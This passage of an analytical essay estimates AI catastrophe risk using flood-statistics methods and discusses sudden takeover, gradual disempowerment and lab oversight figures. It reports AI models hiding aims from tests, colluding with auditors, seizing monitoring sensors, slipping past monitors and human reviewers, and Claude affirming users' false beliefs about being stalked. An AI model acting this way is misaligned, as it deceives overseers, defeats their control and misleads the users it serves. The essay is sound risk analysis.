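A single R is also a simplification. Hospitals may recover in months while a generation of lost teachers takes decades to replace, so the same society can need several windows, just as a city needs one duration for its pipes and another for its pond. Long recovery times also let harm from separate disasters accumulate. If two strikes come ten years apart and R is 20 years, about 600,000 of the first million is left when the second arrives, compared with only about 7,000 if R is 2 years. *Resilience Dynamics of Urban Water Security and Potential for Tipping Points* (2019) models city water supplies in a related way, by adding a series of chronic shocks to a series of acute ones. Heavy damage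 may also slow recovery, which a constant R rules out. If a loss is permanent, R is infinite, so the harm never fades and can be added up over a window of any length.

### Food shocks in American cities

At least one study has applied intensity-duration-frequency curves outside weather. Gomez, Mejia and colleagues (2021), in *Supply chain diversity buffers cities against food shocks*, estimated how often American cities lose a given share of their food supply. They used data on yearly shipments of crops, live animals, animal feed and meat for 284 cities from 2012 to 2015. For each place and type of food, they measured how far the worst of the four years fell below the four-year average.

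Four years of data are too few to fit a curve for one city, so they pooled the data. They sorted 1,221 of these series into six groups by supplier diversity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated the share of each group that had a drop of more than 3 percent, 5 percent and so on up to 15 percent. They then fitted curves to estimate the probability of a drop of any size for a city with any level of supplier diversity. A city with a diversity score of 0.2 has a 25 percent chance of losing 15 percent or more of its supply of some food, which they call a "four-year" shock. At a score of 0.8, the chance is 5 percent. The "100-year" shock is a loss of between 22 and 32 percent, depending on the city.

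The method makes no assumption about what causes a shock, which would be useful for AI. But the curves cover only one duration, a year. A city that received no food for a week would lose less than 2 percent of its yearly supply, too little to count even at the lowest threshold. So these curves can't show whether brief stoppages or long shortages are the greater danger, while rainfall curves do allow that kind of comparison between durations.

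Gomez and colleagues call their probabilities annual, but they count cities whose worst year out of four passed the threshold, so the figures seem closer to four-year chances. If the years are independent, a 25 percent chance over four years is about 7 percent a year, and the "four-year" shock comes about every fourteen years. The hundred-year estimate is also less reliable because it lies well beyond the 15 percent drop at which the fitted thresholds stop. The four years included exceptionally severe droughts, so they may not be typical.

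### Estimating AI catastrophes without a long record

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published intensity-duration-frequency curves for harm from AI. The closest work is probably *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which uses the statistics of extremes to estimate the chance that at least one of n queries to a language model exceeds some risk limit. The calculation is the same as for floods over a thirty-year mortgage, with queries in place of years. If one query in a million exceeds the limit, the chance of at least one such query is 0.1 percent over a thousand queries and 63 percent over a million. The method has no equivalent of duration, because it treats each query as a separate event.

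*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes most analysis of catastrophic AI risk as qualitative and therefore hard to use for setting thresholds.

The most obvious obstacle to drawing curves for AI is that there is no long record of catastrophes to fit. Ten years without one would prove little, since even a yearly chance of 26 percent would leave a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time. Insurers face this problem with much smaller losses. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) considers what happens when a fault in an AI model raises costs for all of a provider's users at once. It finds too little loss data to estimate how such costs cluster, and concludes that the only option is to borrow figures from similar events such as cloud outages.

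Hydrologists often lack records too, but they can pool data across sites. *Statistical regionalization for estimation of extreme river discharges* (Asadi, Engelke and Davison, 2016) estimates rare floods at points on a river that have no gauge by using data from similar points that do. An analyst could likewise pool AI incidents across companies or countries, but many of these use the same few models, so one fault could affect them all at once, as one storm affects many gauges.

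Expert judgement is another option. In July 2021 the river Meuse reached its highest flow ever measured at Borgharen, on the Dutch border. The simulation that Dutch engineers use to set design floods had generated 50,000 years of summer flows, none of which exceeded it. Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok (2024), in *Using the classical model for structured expert judgment to estimate extremes*, asked seven experts to estimate the ten-year and thousand-year flood flows for each of the river's main tributaries. For each flow, the experts gave a middle value and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The researchers knew the ten-year flows from 30 to 70 years of measurements, which they had withheld from the experts. They scored the experts on those estimates and gave most of the weight to the two who did best. Most of the others had been overconfident and had estimated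 too low.

Combining these estimates with the measurements gave the most plausible results. From the measurements alone, the thousand-year flow at Borgharen could be anywhere from 4,000 to about 9,000 cubic metres a second, and adding the experts' estimates narrowed that range. But the method assumes that people who judge ten-year floods well also judge thousand-year floods well, which Rongen and colleagues call one of its most crucial assumptions. Their results give some reason to doubt it. One of the two best experts put the thousand-year flood at exactly twice the ten-year flood on every tributary, while the other put it at between 1.6 and 7 times, depending on the tributary. Both were scored only on the ten-year floods, so their scores can't show who was right about the rarer ones.

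For AI, researchers could score experts on how well they predict next year's minor incidents and then ask the best of them about catastrophes. This would require more extrapolation than on the Meuse, where both questions concern water in the same valley, because mass deaths from AI may have quite different causes from a chatbot's bad advice. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, studies AI systems whose behaviour changes abruptly when some parameter crosses a threshold, and links these changes to distributions in which rare extreme outcomes are unusually likely. If AI risk works like that, small incidents may be a poor guide to large ones.

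*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to estimate the risk of events that have never happened. One group writes detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, insurance underwriters separately put a probability and a cost on each, and decision-makers combine the results. The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. To give underwriters something definite to price, a government questionnaire asks insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest.

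The procedure is meant to counter what Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It can't price a catastrophe that nobody has imagined, though repeated rounds should make such catastrophes fewer. Their basic formula adds up losses from separate events that arrive at random, which fits the sudden hazard exactly. The slow hazard doesn't arrive at a particular moment, so a writer would have to describe thirty years of steady deaths, and an underwriter would have to estimate a rate and a duration instead of a single loss.

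Near misses can also make up for a short record, at least for sudden hazards. Suppose ten AI incidents a year come close to disaster, and experts think one in 500 such incidents would become a catastrophe. The estimated rate is then 0.02 catastrophes a year, the same as for the sudden hazard. The one-in-500 figure is the least reliable part of this estimate. If it could be off by a factor of five in either direction, the chance of a catastrophe within thirty years could be anywhere from 11 to 95 percent.

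The count of near misses must also be reliable. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), other security-critical industries define incidents by clear criteria and include events that harmed nobody. In aviation, a crew member becoming too ill to work is a reportable incident even if the plane lands safely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database holds over 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as at an early stage, and most of it so far concerns what causes incidents rather than how often they will happen.

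Near misses are less useful for assessing slow hazards, but analysts may also need them less. A process that kills 100,000 people a year produces a lot of evidence in its first year, provided someone connects the deaths to their cause. The main uncertainty is then how long the process will last.

### A process that keeps changing

A past record would be misleading anyway if AI changes faster than the record grows. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that incidents per unit of AI use appear to be falling while the largest single-incident losses appear to be rising. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 it was a lawsuit against Google alleging that false claims in its AI search results had cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Total incidents can also rise while the rate per use falls. For example,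 if incidents per use halve while use triples, total incidents rise by 50%.

Hydrologists face the same problem in a warming climate. In *Design Life Level*, Rootzén and Katz (2013) recommend stating which years a structure must last through and its chance of failure over those years. In their hypothetical example, a dike must stand from 2015 to 2064 while floods slowly grow. To keep the chance of flooding over those fifty years to 5 percent, it must withstand a water level of 11.5 metres. An engineer who assumed that floods would stay as they were in 2015 would build for only 10.9 metres.

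A return period wouldn't work for this dike because it depends on what happens long after the dike is needed. The average wait for a flood above 11.5 metres is 251 years if the trend continues forever but 788 years if it stops in 2064, although the chance of flooding during the dike's working life is the same in both cases.

For AI, the equivalent would be a statement such as "a 5 percent chance of an event that kills at least 500,000 people within a year, between 2027 and 2036". It gives the window, the horizon and the probability, and it stays meaningful however fast the risk changes. Estimating the probability is harder, because it depends on the trend in the risk. If the sudden hazard's yearly rate grew by 10 percent a year from 0.02, its chance of striking within thirty years would be about 96 percent instead of 45 percent. If the rate shrank by 10 percent a year, the chance would be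 about 17 percent. Rootzén and Katz show how to state a changing risk, but AI analysts still have to find the trend. Climate models give hydrologists some basis for choosing one, but nobody has an equally well-tested model of AI.

### Catastrophes that can happen only once

Human extinction can't recur, so it has no average time between events, and "return period" is the wrong term for it. Its yearly probability still makes sense. The calculation for the sudden hazard needs only the chance of getting through each year without a strike, so it works even if no second strike is possible. Engineers also assign yearly probabilities to events that no gauge has recorded. Some Dutch flood defences have a safety standard of one failure in 100,000 years, far longer than anyone has measured a river.

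If the sudden hazard could strike only once, expected deaths would be about 450,000. The earlier figure of 600,000 allows for more than one strike.

The harder problem is that nobody can check such a probability against repeated outcomes, so it has to rest on judgement and on the steps that lead up to the event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits the probability of an existential outcome into two parts:

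P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without that catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids every existential outcome after a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe within thirty years is 45 percent and Q is 99 percent. Such catastrophes then add about 0.45 percentage points to existential risk. A curve could help to estimate the 45 percent, since catastrophes short of extinction can in principle happen more than once. It can't help to estimate Q, which depends on how well the survivors cope.

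The last term covers outcomes that don't require such a catastrophe, including gradual and permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that analysts can't omit this term unless they explicitly assume it is zero. Analysts who fit curves only to mass deaths make that assumption implicitly.

### Influence as a level

Adding up yearly shortfalls in influence counts the same loss more than once, so an analyst can average influence instead, as hydrologists do with a river's flow. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2023) describes the 7Q10, the lowest seven-day average flow that occurs on average once every ten years. To estimate it, a hydrologist takes the lowest seven-day average from each year and fits a distribution to those values, as she would for rain. Regulators use such figures to decide how much pollution a river can safely take.

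An analyst would first need a measure of influence to average. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes one for culture, with separate scores for who produces it, who selects what people see, how much of their social time people spend with other people, and how diverse AI-made culture is. The selection score, for example, uses the share of content selection decisions that people meaningfully oversee, weighted by each channel's reach. Each of these choices is open to dispute, and even when the score is high, people could be losing influence in ways the index doesn't measure.

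Suppose such an index starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 a year for thirty years, with 0.5 as the danger level. The average over the latest year reaches 0.5 about halfway through year 26, but the average over the latest ten years reaches it only at the end of year 30. The longer window, which helped the analyst notice the slow hazard when the measure was deaths, delays the alarm by more than four years when the measure is a falling level. A short window can instead set off an alarm over a temporary failure. If a failure cut the index to 0.1 for one month, an alarm based on the one-month average would go off even if everything then returned to normal.

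Energy researchers face a similar choice when they study spells of little wind and sun. *Measuring the Dunkelflaute* (2024) compares searching for shortages of a fixed length with tracking each shortage from beginning to end. The fixed-length search underestimates how long shortages last and overestimates their number. An analyst measuring influence could likewise record when the index first drops below 0.5 and how long it stays there.

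But river flow and wind recover after a low period, so each year adds another low value to the data used to estimate how often lows occur. Human influence may decline only once, and we can't estimate how often declines happen from a single one. Averages over several time windows can still describe how far influence has fallen and for how long, but estimating the probability of such a fall requires an argument about causes.

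## Sudden AI takeover

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on this risk for two decades, makes one of the most detailed arguments that people could lose control of the world within months. *The Problem*, which MIRI published on its website in February 2025, is about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including science and war. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent unless governments step in soon.

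### The argument for a fast takeover

MIRI sees no reason why AI should stay at the human level for long. In three days, AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to playing better than any person. AI systems that can do AI research could also improve their successors, which would then do the research even better. But Go is well suited to fast learning, because a program can play millions of games against itself in a few days and the rules determine who won. Few problems in the physical world give such quick and certain feedback.

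Companies want AI that can finish long and difficult projects, and MIRI argues that such an AI must pursue goals, in the limited sense that it keeps adjusting its plans until it gets a particular result. The chess program Stockfish does this without any feelings about its opponent. But developers can't choose an AI's goals directly. They reward a model for good behaviour, and the model may end up with goals that merely coincided with good behaviour during training. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat because these once went with good nutrition, but that taste now leads people to eat junk food.

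Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody around who might switch the AI off. An AI with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to take control, and to behave well until it could succeed. MIRI expects such an AI to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can "strike decisively". It cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave a model secret instructions during training, and the model kept them secret when researchers tested it. The experiment shows that tests can miss a hidden aim, but because the researchers planted this one, it doesn't show that ordinary training creates them.

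This part of MIRI's argument is hard to check, because an AI that is good at hiding its aims will behave well in tests whether or not MIRI is right. Good behaviour is then only weak evidence against the argument, though it isn't evidence for it either.

The last step is about how fast such an AI could act. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary people. They would get through about two centuries of thought every week. MIRI accepts that their technology wouldn't advance ten thousand times as fast, because experiments take time. Suppose a weapon would take human scientists nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for test results. The faster scientists would finish the thinking in about eight hours, but the tests would still take a year, so the project would go only about ten times as fast. To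 finish within a month, the AI would have to cut the waiting to a twelfth.

MIRI thinks a superintelligence could rely less on slow experiments by planning carefully and running simulations, as designers of space probes do. It could also favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which work much faster than anything on a human scale. If such machinery copied itself, MIRI writes, its waste products and heat could make the Earth uninhabitable "within a few months". This estimate depends heavily on how far an AI can do without slow experiments, and MIRI supports its view on that point with reasons and analogies but no measurements.

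### Years of preparation, weeks of harm

Even if MIRI is right about how fast the attack would be, it would be only the last stage of a takeover. A hypothetical timeline shows how the stages might fit together.

| Date | What happens | Deaths so far | Can people still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | A company trains a model with aims that its tests don't reveal | 0 | Yes |
| 2029 to 2031 | The model comes to run data centres, factories and much of the company's research | 0 | Yes, at a growing cost |
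| October 2031 | Copies of the model control enough computers and factories to survive a shutdown | 0 | No |
| 1 March 2032 | The AI attacks | Thousands | No |
| 31 March 2032 | The attack has reached every continent | Billions | No |

An analyst who counts deaths month by month finds none for more than three years, then the deadliest month in history. All the deaths occur in that month, but the preparation happens earlier, and the point of no return comes five months before anyone dies. The onset time is less than a month if we count from the attack, but over three years if we count from the training run.

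People also disagree about when the point of no return comes. MIRI places it when someone achieves superintelligence, because it expects a superintelligence to win any contest with people. If the model in the timeline was superintelligent from the start, that was January 2029. Someone who thinks AI would need years of help from human engineers and power-station workers would put it much later. Those extra years matter far more for preventing a takeover than whether the attack lasts ten days or thirty.

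The preparation may also look trivial until very late. MIRI warns that people tend to underestimate repeated doubling. If a kilogram of self-copying machinery doubles every day, it weighs about a tonne after ten days, a million tonnes after thirty and a billion after forty, so about 99.9% of the final mass is added in the last ten days.

### Which decisions people would still have

One useful way to compare takeover scenarios is by the decisions they leave to people. In the fastest, a single AI becomes superintelligent so quickly that the world around it has hardly changed. People decide whether to build it and, unless it escapes, whether to release it. After that they have no decisions left, and engineers have no time to correct the AI's faults, even if those faults would have been easy to correct.

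In a variant called the "flash economy", the method for building powerful AI leaks, or its inventors choose to publish it, and many such systems spread through the economy within months. Engineers might be able to fix any one of these systems, but nobody has time to organise fixing them all.

Slower scenarios unfold over years, so people also decide how much of the economy to automate and how to respond to each warning. In one scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, AI systems learn to make results look good instead of improving them. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. Engineers patch each failure they discover, and the patches work for a while. Eventually the systems forcibly seize the sensors and cameras that measure their performance, and kill or disempower everyone who might interfere.

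Slow takeover scenarios assume that people will keep using AI systems that repeatedly go wrong, usually on the grounds that a company or country that stops may lose money or power to competitors. Fast scenarios don't need this assumption, but they need a much more capable AI, because it has to defeat the rest of the world starting with almost nothing. In most slow scenarios, AI already runs factories and drones when it turns on people, so a less capable system would be enough.

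A slow scenario can still end in a sudden takeover. In another of Christiano's scenarios, AI systems with hidden aims spread through society for years. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack leaves people vulnerable, and automated systems fail in a rapid cascade. Over a one-month window, this event would look much the same as the one in the fastest scenario, even though people had years to change course.

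Those years help only if a warning comes before the point of no return and persuades enough people to act on it. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, people who doubted that AI posed much risk said they would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 1 percent if testers found a model able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. That increase may not be enough to make them support shutting down a profitable technology.

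### How much AI research AI now does

The fastest scenarios require AI to take over AI research, and two companies have published figures on how far this has gone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of research tasks that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share was 46 percent in October, compared with 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. OpenAI says that people are "still central" to AI development.

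A rate that doubles in seven months is rising fast, but agents that succeed at 46 percent of tasks can't necessarily do half of a research project. If a project consisted of ten such tasks in a row and a single failure ruined it, these agents would finish about one project in 2,400. A single failure is less likely to ruin a real project, because someone (at present, often a human) can catch it and try again.

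Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's own research in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" roughly means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude investigated how staff and AI carried them out. A separate Claude model then rated the level of automation. Because Claude models judged how much of the work Claude led, there is reason for some caution about the exact figure.

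A rough calculation shows what 26 percent could mean for speed. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. The last few tasks that still need people therefore hold back the whole process, and most of the acceleration would come at the end. (The true effect today may well exceed 1.35, since Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 percent of the work.)

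Both companies' figures describe research done under human supervision, on computers that the company provides. They make it more plausible than it was a year ago that AI could soon do most of the work of improving AI, which is one assumption of the fast scenarios. But they don't measure how quickly an AI could seize power or show what its aims would be.

Anthropic's oversight figures, reported by IT之家, are more relevant to takeover. One system checks what agents are about to do. In August it blocked about 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about 0.002 percent. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a human reviewer. People can therefore review only a tiny part of what the agents do, and they rely on software to select it. If MIRI is right that a dangerous AI would hide, human reviewers might not see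 its worst behaviour.

### A waiting period between models

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow this process down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), published in September, argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published in November, proposes that a company that has trained a significantly more capable model be required to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

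Anthropic is starting with a 14-day delay as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the delay could grow.

The 60 to 90 days are a gap in which people can study a new AI model before it helps build the next one, not an estimate of how long a takeover would last. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much such a gap would slow progress, using a mathematical model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait after each new AI model delays superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delays are short because during each wait researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

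Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gets similar results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He stresses that both figures are very uncertain. They also don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's results, since both sets of estimates rest on the same group's modelling.

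Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. The mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical, and had earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he should have written 85 instead of 50. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would then delay such AI by at most 84 days, even if each wait stopped all progress.

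Beyond the delay itself, the value of the sixty days depends on whether testers can find hidden aims in that time. MIRI expects that they can't. The waiting period also restricts only one use of a new model. A company could still release it to customers on the first day, so other parts of Amodei's plan, such as mandatory outside testing, would have to deal with any harm the model might do to or through them.

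### Would institutions and the physical world slow AI down?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Two of them had set out this view in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. In one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so cures won't arrive as fast as drugs are discovered unless testing also gets faster.

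They also doubt that AI research is as close to automation as one might infer from the companies' figures. AI has improved quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is important evidence against the fastest scenarios, because a self-improving AI would have to choose good research questions as well as finish two-hour tasks. They call this a first result, though, and plan to repeat the test with better models.

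Their argument about institutions is harder to apply to a takeover. Rules and procedures slow down people who need permission, such as a company that must run trials before it can sell a drug, but an AI that steals access to a data centre would bypass them. The average hospital or ministry may take a decade to adopt a technology, but a takeover could start in the places that adopt it fastest. Those include the AI companies, where Claude's share of the research rose by about 25 percentage points in six months.

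Physical limits are a better reason to expect delay. An AI that got rid of people before it had robots to run the power stations would soon lose its electricity. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that even the physical world is "not safe", because investors are investing heavily in robotics and companies can pay people to record themselves doing almost any job, then train AI on the recordings. That is a fair reason to think AI will eventually do physical work. But companies would need years to collect the recordings and build the robots, and people could notice what was happening in the meantime.

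If the sceptics are right about these limits, a takeover within weeks is very unlikely without earlier automation. It remains possible after ten years of automation, because people would have removed many of the limits themselves by then. The limits would give people more time to act, but in the slow scenarios people have that time and fail to use it.

### Response time

A short window captures the final stage of a sudden takeover well. If an attack kills most people within a month, a one-month window includes nearly all the deaths, and extending it to a year or a decade adds few more, as with the sudden hazard compared earlier.

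Planners can learn more about what to do by comparing the warning time with the response time than by counting deaths. The warning time runs from the first sign that people could detect to the point of no return. The response time is how long people take to recognise that sign and shut the AI down. The death toll is the same in every scenario that ends in extinction, whether people had two days to stop it or twenty years. It also leaves out the harm of a takeover in which nobody dies but people never regain control.

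Suppose officials need 20 days to confirm a warning, 10 to agree on a shutdown and 15 to carry it out, for a total of 45 days. They succeed if the warning comes 60 days before the point of no return but fail if it comes 30 days before, regardless of how many people the attack would kill.

Nobody knows what the warning time would be. If it averages 60 days and follows an exponential distribution, in which short warnings are more common than long ones, officials who need 45 days have a 47 percent chance of acting in time. If they could act within 15 days, their chance would be 78 percent. How quickly they can act depends largely on preparation. MIRI proposes that governments build an "off switch" for advanced AI, which would require tracking the hardware, confining the work to a limited number of monitored sites and deciding beforehand who gives the order. MIRI warns that shutting AI down will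 become harder and more expensive as the economy comes to depend on it, so the response time may grow while officials decide whether to build the switch.

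## Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that growing dependence on AI could lead people to lose control of their future even if no AI attacks them. Companies, governments and individuals would each have good reasons to let AI do more, and together these choices could produce a world that no longer depends on people or responds to them. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

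### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on people may be a more important, though less visible, source of influence. Economies, states and cultures have always needed people to run them, so they have had to keep enough people alive, educated and willing to cooperate. This protection is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has had it.

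A customer can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it because someone wants her work too. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but someone still has to know which sums to do. AI may eventually do both, and wages would then stop being people's main source of income. What people want would also have less effect on what companies produce.

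Economists often object that there will always be something useful for people to do at some wage. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, accepts this in principle, but he told 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, that employing people takes effort on top of their wages. Companies don't want to hire 12-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour, and adults may one day seem just as unreliable compared with machines.

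Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In some oil-rich countries, which political scientists call rentier states, the government needs its citizens' taxes less and can be less responsive to what they want. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies might be in a similar position, and its automated police wouldn't refuse orders as human officers sometimes do. Oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway has stayed democratic, though it was a democracy before it found oil. Even oil states still need people to staff their ministries and armies, so AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens than oil has.

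On culture, Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas to living things that need human hosts. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he tells it, rejected both violence and sex. This limit wouldn't apply to an idea that AI systems could write, select and pass on to one another. An early and mostly harmless case is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, another company's model, later took on much the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

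### How one loss speeds the next

Kulveit and colleagues argue that power in one area of society can do damage in another as easily as it can protect people there, so governments may not protect people from companies, and voters may not keep governments in line. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI would have the same reason to do this, and more money to do it with as they grew.

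Remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty but makes citizens dependent on the state just as it stops needing their work and taxes. Duvenaud expects that many citizens would become full-time activists for larger payments, which would give governments a reason to limit citizens' power.

Competition makes restricting AI costly. Suppose two economies start at the same size, but one restricts AI and grows by 2 percent a year while the other grows by 4 percent. After thirty years, the first is only 56 percent as large as the second. It falls behind by only about 2 percent each year, so no single year looks decisive.

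The argument relies heavily on AI becoming a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly all work. If employers and armies still needed people for even a few essential jobs, those people could strike or refuse orders. The argument doesn't require any AI to have hidden aims, unlike MIRI's. Duvenaud thinks a mixture of slow and fast loss is most likely. People's influence would erode for some years, much of the military would become automated, and then someone or something would seize power quickly, when few people could still resist.

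### A loss that no death count shows

The English landed aristocracy started out in a strong position but lost power to industrial entrepreneurs, a change that death records from the period would not show. Kulveit and colleagues take this example from a 2025 essay by Millidge, who argues that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when technology changes quickly.

Something similar could happen to a whole population. In a hypothetical country, AI runs the tax office, the courts and the power grid by 2040. Everyone receives a comfortable income, medicine is better than ever, and the death rate is falling. In 2045 voters elect a party that promises to put people back in charge. Its ministers discover that nobody knows how to run these services any more, and that switching off the AI would stop food and electricity within days. They give up, and each year fewer people remain who could teach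 the old skills.

If the loss is permanent, the country passed its point of no return some time before the election revealed it. Yet AI has killed nobody, so the death count is zero over a week, five years or thirty years. Counting deaths over a longer period revealed the slow hazard in the earlier example, but it doesn't help here.

Deaths might still come later. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimated a 50 percent chance that people gradually cede control in a way that ends in extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. These figures are one person's judgement, but on his timeline an analyst who stopped counting deaths in 2035 could miss most of them.

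### Loss of influence with no way back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines humans as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Handing decisions to AI doesn't meet this definition if people can still take them back. Meaningful influence requires working institutions through which people can set important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules that govern AI, but it doesn't require people to supervise every action.

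The paper uses H for people's present influence, from 0 to 1, and Q for the probability that they will keep or regain it. Comparing countries by H alone can miss the one where people are more likely to lose their influence permanently. In one hypothetical country, AI makes most decisions, so H is 0.3, but the government trains staff to take over and can change suppliers, so Q is 0.9. In another, people still make most decisions, so H is 0.7, but parliament is about to give control of the army to AI systems that nobody will be able to switch off, so Q is only 0.2.

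Neither a low Q, which is a forecast, nor a failure to recover by a particular date proves that people have permanently lost their influence. Permanence depends on what people could do later, so past data can't establish it without an argument for why recovery is impossible.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control for humanity as a whole as the collective capacity to "set and reset goals". Because the definition includes "reset", people can lose control even if they are satisfied. This would happen if AI systems gave people in 2050 exactly what they asked for in 2030, but people could no longer ask for anything else.

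### What chatbot conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a smaller kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers looked for conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really her own, or act against her values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

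Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. In some of the severe cases studied, Claude told users they were right to think intelligence agencies were stalking them. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

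Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 2,000, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. In about one in 5,600, the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because people may not notice the harm or may not return to the chat to mention it.

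In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users may report fewer of them, which would leave a larger share of personal conversations in the sample.

Users gave a thumbs up to risky conversations more often than to the average conversation, so companies that train models to earn approval could unintentionally encourage this behaviour. That would fit the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that AI will follow harmful incentives more effectively than people do. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Picking the answers it scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering ones, so the evidence for this incentive is mixed.

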